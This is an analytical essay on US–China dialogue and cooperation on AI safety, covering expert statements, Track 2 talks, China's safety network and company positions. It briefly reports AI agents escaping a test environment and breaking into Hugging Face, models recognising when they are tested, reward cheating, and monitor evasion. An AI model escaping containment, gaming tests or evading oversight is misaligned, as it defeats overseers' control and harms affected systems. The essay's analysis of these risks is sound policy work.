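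### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore's government brought scientists together to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research, and tried to keep politics out of the discussion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed in May. More than 100 experts from 11 countries took part, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua helped plan the meeting with Bengio, Russell and others.

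A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had over 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work in China: Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mostly American AI companies, also sat on the committee.

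The contributors also come from far more companies than the signatories of any IDAIS statement. They include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All contributed as individuals, and according to the document, their views may not be those of their employers. Even so, large companies seldom let staff join an international report on a sensitive subject without approval.

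So many people took part partly because the report committed them to very little. It describes itself as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". It recommends research on testing models that notice when they are being tested, on safeguards that survive changes to an open-weight model, and on monitoring AI agents after release. It argues that countries and companies can share much of this work at "little to no competitive cost". Contributors could therefore support the report without putting cooperation above staying ahead of their competitors.

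The authors go slightly further in places. They tell leaders that it is in their interest to agree to share information and collaborate on research. They also say that better methods will achieve little unless developers have stronger incentives to use them, but they leave it to others to propose those incentives.

### Red lines, superintelligence and the statements of 2026

Two open calls in the autumn of 2025 went much further. In September, over 200 prominent figures urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have reached no such agreement. The call adds little to the evidence on Chinese scientists' views, because those at the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai had already endorsed the same idea.

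In October another group called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* reported on the launch, and tens of thousands have signed since. Yao and Zhang are among the Chinese signatories. This is the strongest demand either has backed, since a prohibition would bind Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. The statement is short and does not specify who would enforce the ban or how anyone would verify it.

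The total number of signatures is weak evidence of scientists' views in either country, because members of the public could also sign. Celebrities and retired politicians help attract attention, but their signatures are not evidence of what researchers want.

On 30 April 2026, scholars from China and the United States also jointly warned about existential risk and called for closer international cooperation, at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). The speakers included Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute. Both belong to the Singapore steering committee.

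A statement on a narrower subject can attract new signatories. Yao, Zeng and Tse signed the *Statement on biosecurity risks at the convergence of AI and the life sciences* from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. So did Weiwen Zhang, who works at a biosafety centre at Tianjin University and had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements.

### What a signature proves

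People who sign these statements repeatedly probably support the cause sincerely rather than out of politeness. Signing is public, so colleagues, employers and officials can hold them to it, and each IDAIS statement required a meeting of up to four days, often on another continent. Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell have signed all five in two and a half years. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, signed the first four. Hinton, Xue and Fu Ying signed those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

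People who run companies are less likely to sign repeatedly. Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed in Beijing but not at the next two meetings, though Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Tian Tian of RealAI signed twice, but his company has a commercial interest in the subject. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai and was the only employee of a Western frontier developer to sign any of the first four statements. Nobody from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the four.

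A joint statement also hides differences between its signatories. Everyone has to accept the wording, so the drafters remove whatever one side could not sign. An American scientist may want the international body while a Chinese colleague cares mainly about the tests, but both sign the whole text. Their priorities would be clearer if each had ranked the proposals separately.

It is even harder to tell how many other researchers agree. The lists for the first four IDAIS meetings contain 58 different people, 25 of whom worked in China. If China had 20,000 AI researchers and only one in 500 wanted binding red lines, that would still be 40 people, more than the 25 on the lists. The organizers could have collected the same signatures just as easily if nearly all 20,000 agreed.

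The organisers weren't trying to find a typical group. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers on how to make such meetings most effective at reducing large-scale risks. The guide came out on the day of the first IDAIS meeting, and Fynn Heide now directs the Safe AI Forum. It makes sense for organisers with this aim to invite influential people who are already concerned, and to leave out professors who dismiss the subject as science fiction. Four of the 58 signatories, including Heide, were Safe AI Forum staff.

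The Chinese signatories are a narrow group. At least six of the 25 have posts at Tsinghua, three more have led the Beijing Academy of AI, and almost all the rest work for universities, laboratories or companies in Beijing and Shanghai. None are based in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters, or in Shenzhen, the home of Tencent and Huawei. On nearly every statement, most of the Chinese names that foreigners recognise belong to a few senior people, above all Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng. Ten statements signed by Yao show how strongly Yao feels, but they are not ten independent pieces of evidence about what Chinese scientists think.

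Western signatories are not typical either. Many work for organisations that exist to reduce AI risk, such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity and has signed none of the IDAIS statements. Concern about existential risk brought most of the IDAIS signatories together, but few AI researchers in the UCL survey named it as their greatest worry.

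LeCun has disagreed publicly, but a Chinese researcher who thinks red lines are a waste of time has little reason to say so, since Beijing publicly favours cooperation and senior colleagues have signed the statements. The absence of well-known Chinese opponents is therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers agree.

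## The record of think tanks and expert dialogues

A long-running dialogue is better evidence of priorities than a joint statement, which a scientist can sign after a single meeting. To keep a dialogue going for years, an institute has to find money, assign staff and persuade busy people to keep coming. One of the longest-running AI dialogues is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University. Their experts first met to discuss AI and national security in October 2019.

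### Seven years of talks between Brookings and CISS

Brookings proposed the dialogue. By about 2018, people in Washington and Beijing had begun to talk about an AI arms race, but the two governments hardly discussed the technology with each other. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explains in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that he and his colleagues feared each country would invest because the other did, until the two stumbled into a war neither wanted. The organizers kept the talks bilateral because they thought nuclear norms had started between the superpowers and spread from there.

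Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled in the same discussion that Brookings approached the centre's head, Fu Ying, at a forum in July 2019. The teams met three months later and have since met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic.

Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl write in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that two philanthropies paid for the talks, the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest set up. The funding is therefore better evidence of the donors' priorities than of Brookings' or CISS's. But both institutes contributed senior people. Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, and Hass had worked on China at the White House.

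The ninth round took place in Munich in February 2024, and the twelfth was held there a year later. Tsinghua CISS counted 14 rounds by June 2026, or about two a year. The pace seems to have slowed, since only two rounds took place in the 16 months after February 2025. Still, the dialogue has continued through two changes of US president.

By April 2024, according to Hass and Kahl, the experts agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that people should supervise such weapons and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Americans gave up little by accepting this, because the Pentagon already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

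The participants' assessments are mixed. Xiao said in January 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aims of establishing an open channel and some trust among the experts, but that political tension had limited its progress. Hass said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that some meetings had felt as if nothing was happening, while others had brought sudden advances. David Edelman, another American member, said the talks were based on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other.

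### Two glossaries

The experts found early on that they were using the same words for different things. Each team wrote its own glossary, although China Daily has described the result as a "shared glossary". The Americans drew on US government publications where they could, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) stresses that none of the definitions is official. The Chinese team's first list appeared in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

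Separate lists are useful because a compromise definition would hide the differences that cause trouble in negotiations. Dong Ting of CISS told China Daily that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

The American experts' entry for existential risk, for example, covers any event that permanently harms at least 20% of the world's population, or makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. Many AI researchers instead use the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The American definition of catastrophic risk applies the same percentages to a single country, so the population threshold would be nearly 70 million people in the US and about 280 million in China. In the 2026 survey of American security specialists, a catastrophe meant more than 10 million deaths. Two officials could therefore agree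 to report "catastrophic" risks and have very different events in mind.

The work has been slow. At the twelfth round, the teams proposed 20 AI risk terms and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added those nine to its list in March 2025 and only one more in the next ten months, while the technology changed greatly.

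Chinese participants have asked whether such talks are worth having. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a Tsinghua CISS podcast episode with guests from two Shanghai universities and Alibaba's research institute, includes a segment on whether Track 2 is "merely talking". Edelman defends Track 2 by arguing that officials lack the time to hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies. Private experts can do that work, and governments can then adopt an idea or deny any connection with it.

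### Other channels

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund run a long-running expert dialogue on the digital economy, separate from the dialogues on AI. The eighth round brought together former officials, academics, think-tank staff and people from industry in Beijing in October 2025. According to the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), their subjects included semiconductors, one of the most contentious issues in the relationship.

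The IDAIS meetings mainly involve scientists. They share more topics than participants with the Brookings talks, although Fu Ying has taken part in both. The Cambridge workshops on AI ethics dealt more with trust and values than with military risk.

Xiao Qian thinks direct contact between researchers has become harder. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an article for the American magazine Foreign Policy (Xiao, 2026), she asks for meetings online or in third countries, where experts need not fear that attending will affect their future travel or harm their employers. If that fear is common, experts who keep attending dialogues are taking a risk for the sake of cooperation.

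### How China got a counterpart to the AI safety institutes

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is the main Chinese institution for dialogue on AI safety. It first appeared publicly in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

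Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a Beijing conference the following June, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese one. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become China's institute, and some put up websites that presented them as the institute.

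The solution was a network, so the government did not have to choose a winner. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

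Three people with different kinds of influence did much to build the network:

- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it to foreign audiences. She also disagreed publicly with Yoshua Bengio over open-source models, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find.
- Andrew Yao brought scientific standing and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
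- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the committee that called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control.

CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. But in 2025 the network had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff.

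The network's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts it after, which also suggests that the network was designed with foreigners in mind. Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. A body that tested Chinese models and could delay their release would have been a bigger commitment, at a time when the government wanted AI to speed up economic growth.

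Several of CnAISDA's members test models themselves. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used software from the British institute for these tests. China therefore has people who could take part in shared testing, even though CnAISDA doesn't organise it.

The experts worked for years to create the network, which is good evidence that it was a priority for them. The government lent its name but, as of 2025, no visible budget, which suggests support more than priority.

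### What Chinese institutes want from the talks

In the months before the official dialogue began, Chinese experts publicly called for it. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the governments to revive their AI talks, and at Munich in February, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, according to Concordia AI.

In the September article, Xiao proposes that the two countries start by addressing misuse by terrorists and criminals. They could list the kinds of infrastructure that AI-enabled cyberattacks must never target and other cyber operations they consider unacceptable. A joint technical group would compare methods for testing models. For emergencies, she suggests that the relevant agencies designate contact points, which would be easier to set up than a full crisis system.

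A recent American case shows how a malfunction could start the kind of crisis she fears. 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* ("A turning point for US–China AI?"), recounts a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer caught the error in time.

Xiao criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls. She also criticises Beijing, which she writes "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" and so lets the United States set the terms. This complaint could annoy officials, so it is better evidence that she wants the talks to succeed than general praise for dialogue would be.

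Her colleague Sun Chenghao is more cautious about military subjects. In the June 2026 report from CISS, he advises the governments to build on principles they already share before attempting detailed military talks. Track 2 experts could begin by working out which strategic weapons, besides nuclear ones, should always stay under human control. He also says China and the US should not form a "G2" that governs AI for everyone else.

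Qi Haotian, another contributor to that report, expects neither side to make voluntary concessions on military AI and warns that both could "win the race but lose security". He supports risk management but does not expect either government to put it ahead of military advantage.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations takes a similar position. After the September summit, its researcher Liu Chong proposed a common language for AI risks, according to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* ("China proposes a common language for AI risks"), which cites an account in the South China Morning Post. The countries would need shared criteria for when an AI system is dangerously autonomous, what counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training.

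Unlike the IDAIS signatories, Liu prefers adjustable thresholds to fixed red lines, because he thinks the technology changes too fast for a clear boundary. He says that the countries need not share key technology or model parameters, and that risk management should continue even if their rivalry gets worse. He asks American companies to take the lead in disclosure, since many of the best US models are closed.

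His colleague Li Yan, who directs the institute's research on technology and cybersecurity, argues in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* ("Why safety red lines are needed") that the two countries should talk because neither yet knows where AI is heading. She thinks China could offer its experience in regulating algorithms and synthetic media, and the US its experience in deploying frontier models safely. But she says success depends partly on whether Americans give up zero-sum thinking.

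Both institutes want to manage risks separately from the competition over technology. The idea is attractive but hard to apply to chips, because an American official may see export controls as a way to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, while Li counts severed supply chains as unhealthy competition.

### American support for talks

American think tanks have made similar proposals. At the Brookings panel in October 2026, Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", in which the governments would start by discussing a few incidents, including ones already public, and build from there. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on problems such as how to confine an AI agent or test a model that recognises it is being tested. According to China Daily, he was aiming for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained rivalry.

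Before the May summit, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) accepted that earlier dialogues had failed but argued that AI still belonged on the agenda. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) said the leaders should work towards a common understanding of AI before anyone negotiated specific outcomes.

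The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, went further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the two governments to discuss how to pace the development of the most advanced models. Unlike an exchange of views, pacing would require sacrifices from both countries. But the paper only proposes exploring the idea, so it doesn't show how much of the American lead the think tank would give up.

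Some Americans favour dialogue for competitive reasons. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say that safety talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. People can support talks for this reason without wanting to restrain their own country. Such support may last longer than support based on idealism, though Chinese participants who read these arguments may become less frank.

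### Doubts in Washington

Think tanks seldom have a single view on cooperation. A Council on Foreign Relations survey found that many experts thought a treaty would help, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who works at the council, argues that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the US-China relationship allows. He says the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits.

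He doesn't oppose all contact. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He disagrees with Sheehan mainly about what might follow the first talks.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, objects to treating AI as an arms control problem. Inspectors can count missiles but have no comparable data on AI, and the two countries see its risks differently. He suggests standards, principles and guidelines as a more realistic subject. Supporters could reply that shared tests would produce some of the missing data, which is one reason to start with technical exchanges.

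Other sceptics doubt that China would keep an agreement. They can point to September 2015, when Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets. Such hacking seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. This precedent is a serious objection to any AI agreement whose violations would be hard to detect.

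The risk that China would not keep an agreement is a weaker objection to an incident channel than to a pause in training. If China failed to warn the US about a runaway agent, the US would be roughly where it would have been without the channel, as long as its defenders had not relaxed because they expected a warning. If China secretly broke a pause, the US could lose its lead.

Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers fear that leaks from technical cooperation could help China improve abilities with military uses. A good test for whether a model can help build a bioweapon, for example, may reveal which steps are hardest. Testers could reduce this danger by exchanging general methods and keeping the most sensitive questions secret, but they would then learn less from each other.

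The bluntest arguments for winning the AI race come from politicians and defence specialists such as Thomas Mahnken. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said rushed regulation would lose the race to China (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, replies that American AI companies seem to feel the most pressure from one another. If so, an agreement among them would relieve some of the pressure to rush, whatever China did.

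### Suspicion in Beijing

Chinese sceptics mostly criticise American proposals and seldom criticise cooperation itself. When the heads of leading US developers called for a slower pace in September 2026, Chinese state newspapers responded within days. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times described it as a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI and exclude it from global governance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In June, People's Daily Online (2026) had accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation.

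The editorials ran in state media, so they show what the Party wanted readers to hear. Leia Wang, a scholar at Carnegie, told CBS that China's government also sees calls for a slowdown as an American bid for technological dominance. Some of the evidence for this suspicion is public, since Dario Amodei openly says he wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible.

The suspicion also has some logic behind it, because the country in the lead loses less from a pause, unless its rival cheats. If American developers are six months ahead and both countries stop for a year, the Americans are still six months ahead when work resumes. Without the pause, Chinese developers might have caught up.

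The argument weakens as Chinese models catch up. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models scored about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. A pause when the models are nearly equal would preserve very little American lead in them. It might still leave the US with more advanced chips, so Chinese analysts would probably want any deal on the pace of AI development to cover export controls too.

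Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. A November article in the Party journal *Qiushi* partly supports this. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the journal did not call for slowing down, which suggests that people can fear AI and still distrust American remedies.

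### Did the dialogues lead to official agreements?

Supporters of Track 2 dialogues often say they prepare the ground for talks between governments. China-US Focus wrote in 2024 that such talks had laid "an important foundation" for the official dialogue. The sequence of events is at least consistent with this claim.

| Date | Brookings–CISS dialogue | The two governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First round | |
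| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi endorse official AI talks |
| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl publish the shared understandings, including human control of nuclear use | |
| May 2024 | | Officials meet in Geneva |
| August 2024 | First American glossary | |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear use |
| February 2025 | Twelfth round | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to resume official talks |
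| June 2026 | CISS counts 14 rounds | |
| September 2026 | | Official dialogue and incident channel announced |

The nuclear statement is the best evidence that expert dialogues influence governments. The experts had agreed on almost the same principle at least seven months earlier, and people such as Kahl and Fu had the contacts to pass it on. But Kahl claimed only that the agreement had "come to light" in the dialogue and that the participants were proud when the presidents endorsed it.

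Other causes could have produced the same result. The Biden administration had already committed in 2022 to human control of nuclear decisions, so it needed no persuading. Concordia AI credits the official meeting in Geneva with leading to the statement. The dialogue may still have helped by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle. It probably contributed, but neither government has published anything that shows how much.

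The Geneva meeting is evidence against the experts having a strong influence on officials. By then the experts had held at least nine rounds of dialogue, partly to prepare for official talks. Hass nevertheless called the official meeting "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. If the experts' preparation had reached the officials, it should have prevented this confusion. Official talks then stopped for two years while the experts held at least three more rounds.

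The main change in 2026 was in the technology. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding software weaknesses, alarmed the Trump administration into opening a dialogue. Singer also cited Mythos as a reason to talk, as did MacCarthy and Schonander. Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors fits this explanation. The experts had discussed misuse by such actors, but officials worried about hackers could have reached the same idea on their own.

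Dialogue may matter more once leaders have decided to act, because someone then has to define what counts as an incident and choose whom to call. According to 陈, Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, an American organisation that works on relations with Asia, said soon after the September summit that he understood the incident channel was already operating. Official adoption of terms or reporting thresholds from the two glossaries would be much clearer evidence of influence than the order of events.

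## What companies have said and promised

Companies have more to lose than the professors who sign calls for slower AI development. If governments act on those calls, a company might have to delay a product, admit inspectors or turn away customers. Companies also address several audiences, so what they publish may differ from what they write to their own government, and both may differ from the promises that outsiders can check.

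### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority on superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies release their models. The OpenAI leaders wanted the public to set the limits democratically and did not want similar rules for much weaker technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They didn't mention China, but the authority could hardly have been effective without Chinese members. In June, Altman told a conference in Beijing by video link that China had some of the world's best AI researchers and that he hoped they would help make advanced AI safe.

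OpenAI gave up little by proposing this, since no government was about to set up such a body. TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a statement that spring saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but all three companies kept building more powerful models.

OpenAI took a very different tone in March 2025, in a letter answering a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. The company warned that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown how narrow the American lead was. It wanted Washington to use export policy to spread American AI abroad and to persuade allies to keep out some Chinese chips and models. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) excerpts the letter but calls the story of a US–China race misleading. In May, in a public letter about its corporate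 structure, OpenAI wrote that it wanted "democratic AI" to win over "authoritarian AI".

The 2025 documents don't strictly contradict those of 2023, because a company can want both to beat China and to have international inspectors. But the companies had gone from describing China as a source of talent to presenting it as the main reason for government help. They were also addressing a new administration, which wanted to hear about winning.

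By June 2026 OpenAI had joined Anthropic in asking for an international body again, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Altman then said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work so society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

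The most detailed proposal came on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their post at length but does not mention China. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") adds that Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

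Altman seems to have had American rivals in mind first. When OpenAI published the measure on which it wants to base the limits, he said he hoped the field could agree on common limits and that the discussion could build on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a set of voluntary promises that American labs made in September, and no Chinese company belongs to it. The blogger thezvi quotes Altman's remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The 2023 proposal was therefore more international than the 2026 one, though the 2026 one is much closer to something companies could start doing.

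OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. It also gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its figures. These choices show that OpenAI will sometimes give up time for safety, but not what it would give up for an agreement with China.

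### Anthropic and the order of the steps

Dario Amodei has been more consistent. In a 2024 essay, he argued that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by denying rivals advanced chips, and then negotiate from strength. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he defended chip controls again, including in an interview with ChinaTalk.

Amodei's position on the pace of AI development has changed more. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and said that slowing global AI development would probably be good if it were possible. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits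 on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

China is therefore included last, though Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he also describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The newspaper notes that he gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

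Amodei claims in his plan that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He therefore supports cooperation with China but doesn't make it a priority in the strict sense of putting it above the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants restrictions on chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers).

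In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new US–China incident channel in a footnote. He called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has made sacrifices for some of its views. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, notes that the company refuses to sell to companies based in China, at substantial cost. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. The delay was for safety, but the refusal to sell was for the American lead. Chinese officials also have other reasons for suspicion, such as the reports mentioned in CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*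 that Anthropic had engineers working inside the US National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This fits the view that no company dares to slow down alone, but outsiders couldn't distinguish such a company from one that supports a slowdown only in words.

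### Could a shared limit work across borders?

Altman and Brockman want to base their limits largely on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A limit would forbid them to go below a certain loss until they had shown that their safeguards worked. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and the newest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as they usually are, GPT-3.5's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.7 equally likely word-pieces. For the newest models, the figure is below about 2.2.

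Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"), his main objection was that the loss describes only the first stage of training, and that developers can then make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

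| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. He said a limit on the first stage alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would rather combine capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build the next one.

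The two companies disagree more about measurement than about whether to have limits. Their argument also matters for China, although IT之家's account of Kaplan's reply doesn't mention this. OpenAI calculates the loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the figures, and Pachocki accepts that labs' numbers are hard to compare. A Chinese developer would need a common test text and a reason to trust it. Capability tests are easier to share, since anyone can run them on a Chinese open-weight model. But the models that matter most for self-improvement are unreleased. Checking them would require Beijing to let auditors into Chinese labs and Washington to let them into American ones.

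### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in early 2025 that countries set up both a joint research centre for advanced AI, like CERN, and an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That February, in a post announcing that Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, he and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI. In its submission to the White House the next month, Google complained that chip export rules burdened American cloud companies. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's plan in September 2026.

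Microsoft's public arguments mostly concern markets. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the AI race with China would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. This gives Microsoft a reason to want common technical standards, but not a reason to slow AI development.

Meta's clearest statement came in 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg defended open models by arguing that closing American ones would not keep them from China and would only put the US and its allies at a disadvantage. Two years later, Meta, Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia warned against restrictions on open-weight models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. On open models, the three companies are closer to Cai Cuihong of Fudan University than to Amodei.

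The French developer Mistral has signed several safety promises, but its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone its AI law. Mistral seems to have said little about cooperation with China. European companies in general have said and promised little, mainly because few of them build frontier models.

### What Chinese companies have signed

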